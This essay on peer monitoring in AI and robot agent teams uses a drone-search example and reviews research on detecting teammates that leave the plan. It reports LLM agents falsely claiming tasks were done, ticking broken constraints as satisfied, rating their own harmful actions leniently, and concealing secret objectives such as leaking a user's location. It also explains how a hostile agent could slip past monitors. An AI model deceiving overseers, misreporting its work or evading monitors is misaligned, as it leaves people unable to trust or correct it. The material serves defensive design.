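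The order puts conventions below progress toward the mission's goals, so if the airport rule counts as a convention, a drone may break it whenever that speeds up the search. A designer who wants drones to follow the rule even then has to put it above the fourth principle.

Rose and colleagues tested much simpler agents, which collected mineral samples on a simulated planet. Some agents sent out false positions for clusters of samples, and the team collected less as the number of these agents grew. In one defence, an agent compared each report with what it saw. If the two didn't match, it classified the sender as malicious and ignored it from then on. When the samples lay in three clusters, this defence worked better than trusting everyone.

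However, this defence assumes that the observer's own sensors work. An agent with a faulty camera would conclude that one honest teammate after another was malicious, and would end up ignoring all of them. SOCFAD's approach would be a useful addition because it does not assume in advance which agent is wrong.

### Whether LLM agents notice their own violations

An LLM agent's description of its own conduct may be false. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses agents that reported tasks as completed when the state of the system showed otherwise. It treats this as a failure of self-monitoring, because the agents never checked their claims against that state, and recommends building such checks into the system.

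Knowing the rules isn't enough to prevent violations. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with five to eight hard constraints each. Over six turns, a simulated user pressed them to improve their proposals, with requests such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model in a side conversation to restate the constraints, and it almost always did so correctly.

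Yet many of the final proposals departed from at least one of those constraints. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, it found departures in between 7.9% of runs (OpenAI's GPT-5.4) and 93.4% (Meta's Llama-3.3-70B). When GPT-5.4 was the judge, it found a higher share for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 rated most of these departures as stretches of a constraint, but human raters found outright violations in 36.6% of the pressured proposals they checked, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn.

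The models' own checks did not catch their departures from the brief. Kruthof asked the models to end with a checklist of the constraints, and examined 282 departures by the five commercial models. The broken constraint appeared on the checklist in 229 of these cases, and the models marked it as satisfied in 223. They never flagged any constraint, broken or kept, so the checklists gave no information about which ones had been broken. Reminding the models of the brief along the way reduced Qwen3-235B's departure rate from 55.4% to 36.0%, but barely changed Llama's.

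These were single models writing proposals, and a drone's position is easier to verify than a research design. Still, the result weakens the case for having agents restate the mission before they start. Restating it can show that they all received the same rules, but not that they will follow them or notice when they don't.

Models are also more lenient with work that appears to be their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and measured how often 14 open-source models still reached the right result. These were models without the long step-by-step reasoning of newer systems. Tsui defined the "blind spot" as:

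$$1-\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{error in its own answer})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}$$

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which suggests that the models often could have corrected the error but didn't.

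*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a similar leniency when ten models rated the safety or correctness of actions. In one test, GPT-5 rated code it had written, some of which failed its tests. When it saw the code in a new conversation, its ratings separated working from failing code with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the code in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same turn. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

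The leniency appeared when the code was in the model's own earlier output. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Letting a model reason more didn't reliably reduce the leniency.

A team can avoid much of this with little effort by giving an agent's log to a fresh copy of the same model, as if the log came from someone else. But Tsui's results suggest that a copy of D's model may still miss most of what D missed. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When those errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

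### Training a model to admit what it did

Self-reports are also useless if the agent lies. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tried to make OpenAI's GPT-4.1 more honest with a small set of exercises. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

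The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a hidden objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address while planning a day trip, and told it to keep this objective secret. Afterwards they asked it directly whether it had hidden goals. The original model always denied having any, while the trained model almost always admitted it and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had no hidden objective. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives uncovered with the share of confessions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

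Surprisingly, learning to admit mistakes about school subjects carries over to admitting secret instructions. This seems to depend on the model learning to give the false answers itself. *Spilling the Beans* also tested a model that learned only to admit false answers the researchers had put into the conversation. Detection fell sharply on two tasks, and the model revealed no details on any task. The method therefore has the drawback of deliberately teaching a model to get some questions wrong.

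For a drone team, this would give B a reason to ask D about its goals and take the answer seriously. But the model in these experiments could read its hidden objectives in its instructions, so the results don't show that a model would report a goal it had picked up during training and couldn't put into words. The model also confessed only when asked.

### When an agent passes its own check

An agent can also introduce errors by comparing itself with its teammates. Suppose the airport is open, but A, B and C have all received a false message that it has closed, so they fly through the zone. D has the correct information, but it notices that it is the only one going round, infers what the others believe and adopts their belief. D then commits the same violation as the others.

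Kaminka and Tambe suggested following the majority when an agent can't tell who is right. They acknowledged that this has clear limitations, though it did quite well in their initial experiments. Its value depends on whether the members make their mistakes independently. If each of D's three teammates has a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is:

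$$3(0.1)^2(0.9)+(0.1)^3=0.028$$

If all three rely on the same message, the chance is the full 10%. LLM agents that run on the same model share much more than a message.

One of the SAM tests shows how an agent can resist a mistaken majority. The attacker running SAM saw the landmark, while the other attacker and the scout missed it. An agent that followed the majority, or imitated the other attacker, would have flown on. The SAM agent inferred that its teammates lacked information it had, and the team recovered.

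SAM relied on the assumption that sensors may miss a landmark but never report one that isn't there. Under that assumption, an agent that has seen the landmark is right, no matter how many others haven't. But if two teammates mistook a different hill for the landmark, the SAM agent would adopt their belief and land in the wrong place.

For constraints, a designer can limit the damage by letting comparison with other agents make an agent more cautious but never less. If D sees the others avoiding an area its own map shows as open, it should stay out and ask why. It should also stay out of an area its map shows as closed, even if the others are entering it, and warn them. D will sometimes take an unnecessary detour, but it can't enter the airport zone by copying the others.

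None of this helps much if D's goals are corrupt. A self-check compares conduct with a standard, so if an attacker moves the airport zone on D's map, D can check its course, find nothing wrong and fly into the real zone. If the mission is still D's goal, D may notice that its teammates are avoiding the area. But if the attacker has replaced that goal too, D can use the same comparison to find and hide the differences its teammates might notice. Kaminka and Tambe compared agents only with their teammates partly because they could assume that teammates weren't hostile. Training D to confess won't help either if the attacker has swapped its model or controls its radio, so A, B and C would have to judge D by what they can observe themselves.

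## Social awareness and the detection of a peer that has left the plan

B can't read D's plans, but it can see where D flies and compare that with what the rest of the team is doing. In the late 1990s, Kaminka and Tambe built this comparison into rule-based agents and worked out what it can guarantee. They had been developing simulated helicopter pilots and soccer players, and had collected dozens of reports of agents no longer acting in coordination with their team. According to *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2000), the agents involved never noticed these failures, but people watching the screen usually did. When one attack helicopter landed and the other flew on, an observer could tell that something was wrong without knowing which plan either pilot was following.

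Socially attentive monitoring lets agents detect a peer that has left the plan by checking whether the relationships that should hold between teammates do hold, rather than whether the team is getting closer to its goal. Kaminka and Tambe, in *I’m OK, You’re OK, We’re OK*, expected these relationships to be easier to judge than progress toward the goal. For example, a monitor can tell that a convoy has broken up just by detecting two cars driving in different directions, but it needs information about the destination and the roads to check that every car is heading for the right place.

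Even so, no agent can watch all its teammates all the time, so Kaminka and Tambe asked how much an agent has to watch. They call this the monitoring selectivity problem.

### From movements to plans

Before B can compare plans, it has to work out which one D is following. It starts with a library of the plans the team might use, arranged as a tree. For the valley search, part of the tree might look like this:

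```
carry out the mission
   SEARCH      (team plan)
      sweep own sector
   RETURN      (team plan)
      fly home
   LAND NOW    (team plan)
      descend
```

At any moment, a drone follows one path from the top of the tree to the bottom. A recall from the operator would end SEARCH and start RETURN. The designer marks some plans as team plans, which all members must follow together. The plans below them are individual and may differ between drones.

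In the helicopter work, a program called RESL kept a copy of the plan tree for each teammate. It compared the teammate's visible behaviour, such as speed and altitude, with what each plan would produce. It marked the plans that fitted and passed the marks up the tree. For example, if a drone's movement fits "descend", it also fits LAND NOW.

An agent's observed behavior often fits more than one plan. A scout helicopter flying low could be travelling to the landmark with the others, or it could have passed the landmark and gone ahead to look for the enemy. An attack helicopter on the ground could be waiting for the scout, or headquarters could have ordered it to land. With two possible plans for each of three helicopters, an outside observer has eight hypotheses about the team.

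### Testing for disagreement

To test for disagreement, the monitor compares plans from the top of the tree down, as in SOCFAD, but stops when it reaches individual plans. Ambiguity complicates this because one hypothesis may contain a disagreement while another doesn't. Suppose sector 4 is a long strip beside the route home, so a drone searching it flies much the same course as a drone going home. D is flying south along the strip. B is searching, and can see that A and C are searching too. Two plans fit D's movement, which leaves B with two hypotheses:

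| A | B | C | D | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEARCH | SEARCH | SEARCH | SEARCH | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 |
| SEARCH | SEARCH | SEARCH | RETURN | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 |

The coherence of a hypothesis is the number of agents divided by the number of different plans it assigns to them. Kaminka and Tambe first had the monitor choose the hypothesis with the highest coherence, reasoning that teammates try to work together and so usually agree. Here, B would conclude that D is still searching and raise no alarm.

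A monitor can correctly detect a disagreement even when it is wrong about its teammate's plan. In one test, a scout had found the enemy and radioed the two attackers to join it, but the message never arrived. The scout saw them sitting on the ground and guessed that headquarters had ordered them to land, when they were still waiting for its message. Neither plan involved joining the scout, so it was right to raise the alarm. But in these experiments the diagnosis failed whenever the monitor had chosen the wrong hypothesis, as it had here. Similarly, drone B could correctly report that D has left the plan and then respond to the wrong cause.

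### One monitor has to accept false alarms or misses

A detection method is *sound* if it raises no false alarms and *complete* if it misses no real disagreements. The optimistic rule, which chooses the most coherent hypothesis, is sound. If all four drones are searching, "everyone is searching" is among B's hypotheses and no hypothesis can be more coherent, so B never raises a false alarm. The rule is not complete, because B misses the disagreement if D is on its way home.

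A pessimistic monitor chooses the *least* coherent hypothesis. This is complete, because any real disagreement appears in at least one of the monitor's hypotheses. But B would then raise the alarm every time D flew south to search its own sector.

Kaminka and Tambe proved that no fixed rule based on coherence alone can be both sound and complete. One teammate whose behaviour looks the same under two plans is enough to show this. B sees D fly south whether D is searching or going home, so B has the same two hypotheses either way. A fixed rule therefore makes the same choice in both cases and is wrong in one. To do better, B needs more evidence, such as an answer from D or a view of what D does next.

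The landmark tests show the trade-off. The three helicopters ended up following different team plans in six of the eight combinations of seeing and missing the landmark, and agreed in the other two. The results depended on both the rule and the monitor:

| Monitor and rule | Disagreements found (of 6) | False alarms (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, optimistic | 4 | 0 |
| One attacker, pessimistic | 6 | 2 |
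| The scout, optimistic | 6 | 0 |

The optimistic attacker missed two cases because the scout keeps flying whether or not it has seen the landmark. The pessimistic attacker raised an alarm in all eight cases, so its alarms carried no information.

A single monitor can also use both rules together. It can trust the optimistic rule when that rule finds a disagreement, and the pessimistic rule when that rule finds none. It has to ask only when the two rules give different answers, which reduced the number of cases the attacker had to verify from eight to four.

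### When every member watches

The scout did better because it watched more informative teammates. Attackers fly on the way to the landmark and land once they reach it, so their behaviour shows which of these plans they are following. The scout also knew its own plan for certain and could see whether an attacker's behaviour was compatible with it.

*Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* generalises this. Let $M(A,B/P)$ be the set of plans that, as far as agent $A$ can tell, fit agent $B$'s behaviour while $B$ follows plan $P$. Agent $B$ is a "key agent" for two plans $P_1$ and $P_2$ if no plan fits its behaviour under both:

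$$M(A,B/P_1)\cap M(A,B/P_2)=\varnothing$$

If $A$ is following $P_1$ and watches a key agent that is following $P_2$, it is certain to notice the disagreement. Among the drones, A, B and C are key agents for SEARCH and RETURN, because sweeping back and forth across a sector looks nothing like flying home. D isn't one while it is in sector 4. Suppose only D has received the operator's recall:

| Watcher | Its own plan | What it sees | Plans that fit | Result |
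|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | SEARCH | D flying south in sector 4 | SEARCH or RETURN | No alarm |
| D | RETURN | B sweeping sector 2 | SEARCH | Disagreement |

B misses the disagreement, but D is certain of it and can pass on the recall. If all members watch in this way, using only the optimistic rule, detection is both sound and complete, provided that:

- every team plan applies to the whole team;
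- every pair of team plans has at least one key agent;
- all members watch all the key agents;
- a teammate's true plan is always among the watcher's hypotheses.

This is simpler than using one monitor with two rules, and members don't need to send messages to detect the problem. Kaminka and Tambe considered the second condition fairly easy to meet, because teammates usually have different roles and those roles usually look different. Designers can also check before launch that the condition holds. If no member behaves visibly differently under two plans, half the team can follow one plan and half the other without anyone noticing. Where this could happen, the designer can require members to confirm their plan by radio.

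The guarantee is not enough for peer enforcement, because it ensures only that *some* member will notice the disagreement. In the example, that member is D. This works if D is an honest drone that received a recall, but if an attacker has taken control of D, the only drone that knows about the disagreement has no reason to report it.

To catch a hostile D, the others must be able to see a difference in its behaviour that D can't avoid if it is to do any harm. A rule requiring drones to climb to 100 metres before going home would reveal an honest drone that had switched plans by mistake, but a hostile drone could stay low and imitate a search. When D crosses the southern edge of sector 4, for example, its movement no longer fits a sweep of its own sector, and A, B and C can all see that it has left the plan.

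The fourth condition may also fail, because the library contains the plans that designers wrote for the team, and "fly into the airport zone" is unlikely to be one of them. Behaviour that fits no plan in the library is a warning, but if D's behaviour happens to fit an innocent plan, B will assume that D is following it. The problem is greater for LLM agents, because nobody can list in advance everything they might decide to do.

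### Teammates who should differ

Comparing team plans won't catch every departure. If D wanders into sector 3 and starts sweeping it, D and C are doing the same thing when they should be doing different things. The test finds no disagreement because both are following SEARCH.

Kaminka and Tambe use the term mutual exclusion for cases where teammates must not carry out the same plan at the same time. In the helicopter simulation, two pilots sometimes had to avoid rising from behind a hill to shoot at the same time. In robot soccer, an attacker that stayed in its own half might have joined the defenders by mistake. The monitor can use the same plan trees, but a match between teammates' plans now indicates failure. The guarantees are therefore reversed. Assuming the most agreement catches every failure but causes false alarms, while assuming the least agreement causes no false alarms but misses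 some failures. Kaminka and Tambe didn't extend their result for teams in which every member monitors to cover mutual exclusion.

An agent can also compare itself with teammates in the same role. In one run, three helicopters should have left their base together, but one pilot had failed to process its mission statement and hovered above the base. All three had selected the same team plan, so the main test found nothing wrong. The hovering pilot discovered the problem by comparing its flight with that of a teammate of the same rank. This check is less reliable because teammates may have good reasons to fly differently. Designers have to decide for each task how much difference is too much.

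### How many teammates to watch

An agent often cannot watch every key agent. In simulated robot soccer, all the players are key agents for telling whether the referee has stopped play, because they stand still when play stops and run when it continues. But a player can typically see only two or three teammates.

Kaminka and Bowling (2001) proved in *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents* that less watching is enough. All the key agents for a pair of plans must still watch one another, but any other member has to watch only one key agent for each pair that includes its own plan. In the drone example, A, B and C would watch each other, and D would need to watch only one of them. Watching can include listening, since a member can remove the ambiguity by announcing its plan. An enforcer has to be careful about relying on announcements, because D could announce that it is searching while it flies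 home.

The new bound was of limited use in soccer. Kaminka and Bowling reconstructed who could see whom in thousands of game situations and found that players could meet the conditions by sight alone in only about 5% of them. They conjectured that each key agent might need only to watch, or be watched by, one other key agent, a condition that would be met in more than 70% of the situations.

They didn't prove this, and as worded it needs at least one more condition. Suppose A and B watch only each other, and C and D watch only each other. If A and B are searching while C and D are flying home, each drone sees a partner that agrees with it, so none raises the alarm. At least one drone must also watch a drone in the other pair. If every drone's behavior looks different under each plan, a single chain of watching that connects the whole team is enough, because somewhere along it a drone following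 one plan must be watching a drone following another.

### Watching thousands of agents

Monitoring a large team also takes a lot of computation. If each of 20 teammates could be following either of two plans, there are 2²⁰ (over a million) hypotheses about the team. Kaminka and Bowling's algorithm, YOYO, avoids this by considering only the hypotheses in which the teammates agree. If none of these hypotheses fits the observations, the teammates must disagree.

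YOYO uses one plan tree for the whole team instead of a separate tree for each teammate. When B sees A sweeping sector 1, YOYO marks SEARCH as fitting and RETURN as not fitting. When B sees D fly home past the southern edge of sector 4, YOYO marks RETURN as fitting and SEARCH as not fitting. Both plans now have contradictory marks, so the drones can't all be following the same one. A second tree lists the teams and subteams, so YOYO doesn't raise an alarm when two subteams correctly follow different plans.

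Kaminka and Bowling compared YOYO with RESL on randomly generated problems in four test settings. For 3,000 agents, RESL needed an average of 400 to 650 seconds of processor time in the three settings where behaviour could be ambiguous, while YOYO needed less than half a second.

YOYO doesn't identify which agents are involved or how far the disagreement has spread. Its alarm would be enough to justify pausing a mission but not sanctioning anyone. A large team could run YOYO continuously and build separate plan trees only after an alarm, to find out who has left the plan.

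### Listening to messages

Communication helps a team stay together, but it matters less when members can see more for themselves. Kaminka and Tambe measured how long two of their soccer teams took to agree on a new plan, in games lasting 6,000 time steps. The 1997 team's goalkeeping group took an average of 32.8 steps without communication and 5.8 with it. The 1998 players had a better view of the field, and their goalkeeping group averaged 13.3 steps without communication and 3.7 with it. Losing communication significantly worsened the 1997 team's results, but not the 1998 team's. For drones with an unreliable radio, better cameras could make up for some of the missing messages.

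Requiring every member to report its state would require many messages. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) studied a simulated evacuation by 11 agents, using message logs from 1999. Regular reports would have taken about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run, and reporting only changes of plan about 2,000. The agents normally exchanged about 100 messages to coordinate their work, so the researchers built a monitor, OVERSEER, that listened to those messages instead.

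The difficulty is that the agents said very little. OVERSEER overheard only one message for every 20 changes of state, and had to estimate what happened in between. It did this in several ways:

- **Time.** OVERSEER estimated the chance that an agent finished its current plan in each time step as $1-e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is one divided by the plan's average duration. If a sector takes 20 minutes to search on average, the chance of finishing in any given minute is about 5%.
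- **Agreement.** When one member announced a new team plan, OVERSEER assumed that its teammates had switched too.
- **Silence.** OVERSEER learned from an earlier run when agents usually announced a change of plan. If it heard no announcement, it concluded that the change probably hadn't happened yet.

Tracking each agent separately identified the team's state correctly less than 4% of the time. Using all the methods together raised the average to 84%, with individual runs between 72% and 97%. Hiding 10% of the messages from OVERSEER in three of these runs lowered its accuracy by less than 8% in two and by slightly more than 10% in the third. Five people who were new to the task averaged about 60%. The only human expert tested was Kaminka himself, and OVERSEER did better than him in two of three runs.

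These are good results for following a cooperative team, but the method is poorly suited to catching a member that misbehaves. Kaminka and colleagues assumed that agents' messages were truthful. The version of YOYO inside OVERSEER can't represent a team whose members are following different plans, though additional checks can detect many disagreements. The predictions about messages also came from a successful run and were less useful in two runs where agents had crashed or stopped responding.

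A deserter can even benefit from OVERSEER's use of silence. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that D has gone home, and 90% of announcements get through when a drone leaves. If B hears nothing, the chance that D has gone home falls to:

$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times1}\approx 9\%$$

This reasoning is sound for an honest drone, but a drone that means to desert won't announce it, so its silence should leave B's estimate at 50%. B should therefore use overheard messages to decide where to look, not as evidence that a teammate is following the rules.

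### Disagreement is not the same as wrongdoing

Even a perfect test for disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong. If drone D flies home while drones A, B and C keep searching, D may have abandoned the mission, or the operator may have recalled the whole team and only D's radio picked up the message. The plans and the coherence score are the same in both cases. Kaminka and Tambe's diagnosis can narrow down the cause by inferring what each agent must believe, for example that D thinks the operator has recalled the team, but the drones still have to find out whether that belief is true.

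The opposite problem arises when the whole team agrees on the wrong plan. If all four drones take a short cut through the airport zone, the test detects no failure because they are following the same plan. It also detects nothing when a team agrees on a plan but makes no progress. In one of the helicopter tests, the scout never found the enemy and kept searching indefinitely while the attackers waited, but there was no disagreement to detect. In Kaminka and Tambe's preliminary count, failures in the relations between agents made up 30% or more of all reported failures, which still leaves many that this kind of monitoring isn't designed to find.

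A team therefore needs a second check that doesn't depend on agreement. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* cites roboticist Lynne Parker's 1993 experiments with robots keeping a formation. She concluded that the most fault-tolerant strategy was for robots to monitor both each other and their progress towards the goal. For the drones, the second check should also cover the mission's constraints. B would compare every drone's position, including its own, with the boundary of the airport zone and raise the alarm if any drone came too close, even if all four were flying there together.

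## Telling a violation from a fault, a disagreement or a better idea

Once D has flown past the southern edge of sector 4, its peers know it has left the plan but not why. Breaching the airport rule is a violation even if D didn't intend it, but the right response depends on the cause. A reprimand won't help if D's receiver is broken, nor will a corrected map if an attacker is steering D.

### Five explanations

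| Explanation | What may have happened | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate violation | D is cutting through the airport zone to save time | D acknowledged the rule, knows its position, and keeps going after a warning | Sanction D |
| Malfunction | D's positioning is off by two kilometres | D reports one position while its peers see it in another, even when the error gains it nothing | Guide D home and take over its sector |
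| Outside compromise | An attacker is sending D commands | D follows orders that the operator never sent, or fails an identity check | Stop trusting D's messages, cut its access and warn the operator |
| Different information | D has heard that the airport is closed | D can name its source, and its peers can check it | Share the information and correct whoever is wrong |
| Sound but unforeseen solution | D has left its sector to film a cliff that it can't see from inside | The detour breaks no constraint and brings the benefit that D predicted | Let D continue and update the plan |

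The easiest way to start is to ask D where it is, where it is going and why. B should then compare the answers with something D doesn't control. If D claims to be in sector 4 but B sees it two kilometres south of there, the mismatch could mean that D's positioning has failed or that D is lying.

B can also send D the information it seems to lack, such as "You are 600 metres from the airport zone, and the airport is open." A drone with outdated information should turn round or explain why it disagrees. A drone with faulty positioning may accept the correction but need help to follow it. An attacker could make D acknowledge the message and fly on, or turn back only while it is being watched. D's later behaviour is therefore better evidence than its reply.

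Some of these explanations can be true at the same time. For example, an attacker might send an honest D a false notice that the airport has closed. D then has different information from its peers, but the attacker is to blame. If the team expelled D, it would lose a searcher, and the attacker could still deceive C next.

The peers may have to act before they know the cause. At 15 metres per second, D would cover those 600 metres in 40 seconds. A good first step, such as asking D to hover, does little harm under any of the explanations. If D has a good idea, hovering delays it by a few seconds. If D flies on, it is probably unable or unwilling to stop, though it may not have heard the request if its radio is unreliable.

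### When the odd behaviour is an improvement

The possibility that a member has a better idea is easy to overlook because the team's plan contains no example of it. *Command and Control of Teams of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues, 2012) discusses this from the point of view of a human commander, who has to tell aberrant behaviour from behaviour that is "optimal but quirky".

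Researchers compared a scripted patrol with one that had learned its tactics in simulation. The learned patrol had trained with seven vehicles watching for threats from all four sides of an area. In that setting the two did about equally well, with the scripted patrol missing 2.37 threats on average and the learned one 2.47. When the threats came from only two sides, the scripted patrol missed 7.98 and the learned one 3.94. With eleven vehicles and threats from all four sides, the scripted patrol missed 2.32 and the learned one missed none. But the learned tactics came from neural networks, and the researchers had to watch the vehicles for quite a while before they could "essentially guess" the reasons for their movements.

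So an unfamiliar manoeuvre can be better than anything in the script. However, "optimal" here means optimal by a score, which may leave out things people care about. Lange and colleagues also describe agents that learned to control vehicles through practice alone. These agents scored well, but some drove backward or slammed the controls from left to right. The FALCONET training method had agents imitate a human before they practised, which reduced the need to rule out such quirks one by one. Its agents performed at least as well as those that had only practised.

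When D tries something new, its peers should first check whether the new action respects the constraints, because they can do that immediately, while the benefit may take longer to appear. They can test the benefit more fairly if D announces its prediction beforehand, for example "I'll film the cliff from the south and be back in four minutes." An explanation that D gives only after a challenge is weaker evidence because D could have made it up to fit what it had already done.

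Lange and colleagues warn that operators who know that odd behaviour may be correct can become complacent about it. A peer agent that accepts "it may know something I don't" as a complete explanation for odd behaviour would never raise an alarm.

Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues point out in *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control* that human officers can recognise what their subordinates are doing because both had a similar education. Drones that run on copies of one model may also find each other's manoeuvres familiar. That would help them recognise a teammate's good idea, but could also lead them to accept its mistakes.

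### What a monitor can enforce when it can't see everything

What B can find out depends on how the team has set up its monitoring. If B can observe only D's movements and messages, it can check a state, such as "D is in the zone", more easily than an action, such as "D left without telling anyone", because B must have been observing D when the action happened.

The team also has to decide who watches. A single central monitor is simple, but the team loses its monitoring if that monitor fails. Several monitors can pool what they see, but they have to exchange messages, and a member may have reasons to report inaccurately. Monitors can check conduct as it happens or review the logs afterwards, but only checking as it happens can keep D out of the airport zone.

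In each of these arrangements, a monitor may be unable to tell lawful conduct from a violation. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, worked out which rule such a monitor can enforce without ever accusing an innocent agent. In their example, a road has a limit of 60 mph, and cars drive at 60, 70 or 80. The speed camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70, so it can't distinguish a car at 70, which breaks the limit, from one at 60. The strictest rule the camera can enforce fairly is therefore a limit of 70, which catches the cars at 80 and misses those at 70.

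The general method applies to norms with three parts: a condition $c$ that activates the norm, a description $\varphi$ of what the norm requires or forbids, and a deadline $d$. The monitor can ask a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, and situations that give the same answers look alike to it. Any description can then have two versions in terms of those questions:

- $\varphi^-$ holds only when the answers show that $\varphi$ is certainly true;
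- $\varphi^+$ holds whenever the answers leave open that $\varphi$ is true.

Alechina and colleagues replace each obligation $O$ and each prohibition $P$ as follows:

$$(c,\,O(\varphi),\,d)\;\rightarrow\;(c^-,\,O(\varphi^+),\,d^-)$$

$$(c,\,P(\varphi),\,d)\;\rightarrow\;(c^-,\,P(\varphi^-),\,d^+)$$

Under the new rules, the monitor reports a violation only when there is no doubt that one occurred. It reports a broken prohibition only if the prohibition has certainly started, the agent has certainly done the forbidden thing, and the deadline can't have passed. It reports a broken obligation only if the obligation has certainly started, the deadline has certainly arrived, and the agent can't have done what was required. Alechina and colleagues prove that every violation of a new rule is also a violation of the original, and that no other rule with this property, built from the same questions,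 would catch more violations.

Suppose drone B's measurement of drone D's position can be wrong by up to 200 metres. B can then be certain that D is in the airport zone only if it measures D as more than 200 metres inside. Alechina and colleagues note that agents need to know which norms are really in force to decide rationally whether to comply. A hostile D could use the same knowledge to fly through the outer strip of the zone unpunished.

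The designer can close this gap by announcing a zone that extends 400 metres beyond the real one. A drone that enters the real zone is then more than 400 metres inside the announced zone, so B will see it more than 200 metres inside and can be certain of a violation. B still won't accuse any drone that respects the announced boundary. The drawback is that nobody searches the 400-metre strip between the two boundaries.

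B can also ask D a question when D might be in the zone, and reserve sanctions for when B is certain that D is there.

The method has two limits. First, the work can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no questions, since ten questions allow up to 1,024 combinations of answers and thirty allow over a billion. Alechina and colleagues show that the problem itself is hard, so a much faster general method is unlikely. The growth matters little for a handful of drone rules that a designer can work out before launch. Second, the guarantee holds only if the monitor's answers are true, though they may be vague. It fails if the camera sometimes measures 80 when a car is going at 60.

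### How much an alarm is worth

Real monitors do make such mistakes, so B has to treat an alarm as evidence rather than proof. Suppose that 2% of episodes contain a violation, where an episode might be ten minutes of one drone's flight. A monitor catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent episodes. In 1,000 episodes, it would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. The probability that an alarm is correct is:

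$$\frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.05}=\frac{0.018}{0.067}\approx 27\%$$

This is surprisingly low for a monitor that seems accurate. Innocent episodes are 49 times as common as violations, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. A team that expelled a member after every alarm would usually expel an innocent one.

A second monitor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's, both when a violation has occurred and when it hasn't. If both raise the alarm, the probability of a violation is:

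$$\frac{0.02\times0.9^2}{0.02\times0.9^2+0.98\times0.05^2}=\frac{0.0162}{0.01865}\approx 87\%$$

Requiring two alarms lowers the share of violations the team catches from 90% to 81%, but it also cuts false accusations from 49 to between two and three per 1,000 episodes.

If the second monitor always makes the same errors as the first, it raises the alarm exactly when the first one does. Its alarm adds no information, so the probability stays at 27% however many monitors of this kind the team adds.

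The team can also make each alarm more reliable by monitoring situations in which violations are more common. If 20% of the episodes in which a drone leaves its sector without a message contain a violation, the same monitor's alarms in those episodes are correct 82% of the time.

### Teams built from copies of one model

LLM agents that run on the same model are closer to the identical monitors than to the independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents answered questions by betting in a shared market. The errors of agents on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The number of independent forecasters that ten such agents are worth is:

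$$\frac{10}{1+9\times0.68}\approx 1.4$$

A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The difference is within the margin of error, but adding nine more copies of the agent did not visibly improve accuracy.

Suppose that two monitors have the individual error rates from the earlier example, and that their errors have this correlation. The chance that both flag an innocent episode is then:

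$$0.05^2+0.68\times0.05\times0.95\approx 3.5\%$$

That is about 14 times the figure for independent monitors. With the same adjustment to the violations they catch, the probability of a real violation after two alarms is only about 34%. These figures are an illustration, since forecasting errors may not be correlated in the same way as false accusations, but they suggest that a team of copies should not treat two matching accusations as strong confirmation.

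Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data as one possible reason. These correlations are between errors in probabilities, so they don't show that different models are more alike than copies of one model.

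Models can make correlated errors without being alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree more often than chance would predict because both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. If fog makes a drone's lawful flight look like a violation to every monitor, their alarms together are little more evidence than one alarm, whatever the reason for the correlation. But the reason matters to the designer, because a different model won't judge the flight any better from the same foggy images.

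A better approach is to give the monitors different evidence. B could use its camera and C could measure the direction of D's radio signal, while A checks the message log. The designer can then test how often the monitors fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The equivalent for the drones would be how often B and C accuse the same innocent teammate.

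### Letting the agents find the culprit

A team may learn that something went wrong only when its task fails, and then has to work out which member caused the failure. This is called attribution. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, tested whether LLM agents can do it themselves. Their full protocol has five steps:

1. A separate LLM reads a description of the system and lists everything that could have failed, including agents, software, hardware and people.
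2. Each agent reviews its own conduct and what it saw of the others, and names any suspects.
3. The agents read one another's reports and question each other.
4. Each agent votes in private. It can accuse several components or none.
5. A program adds up the votes and names the component or components with the highest scores.

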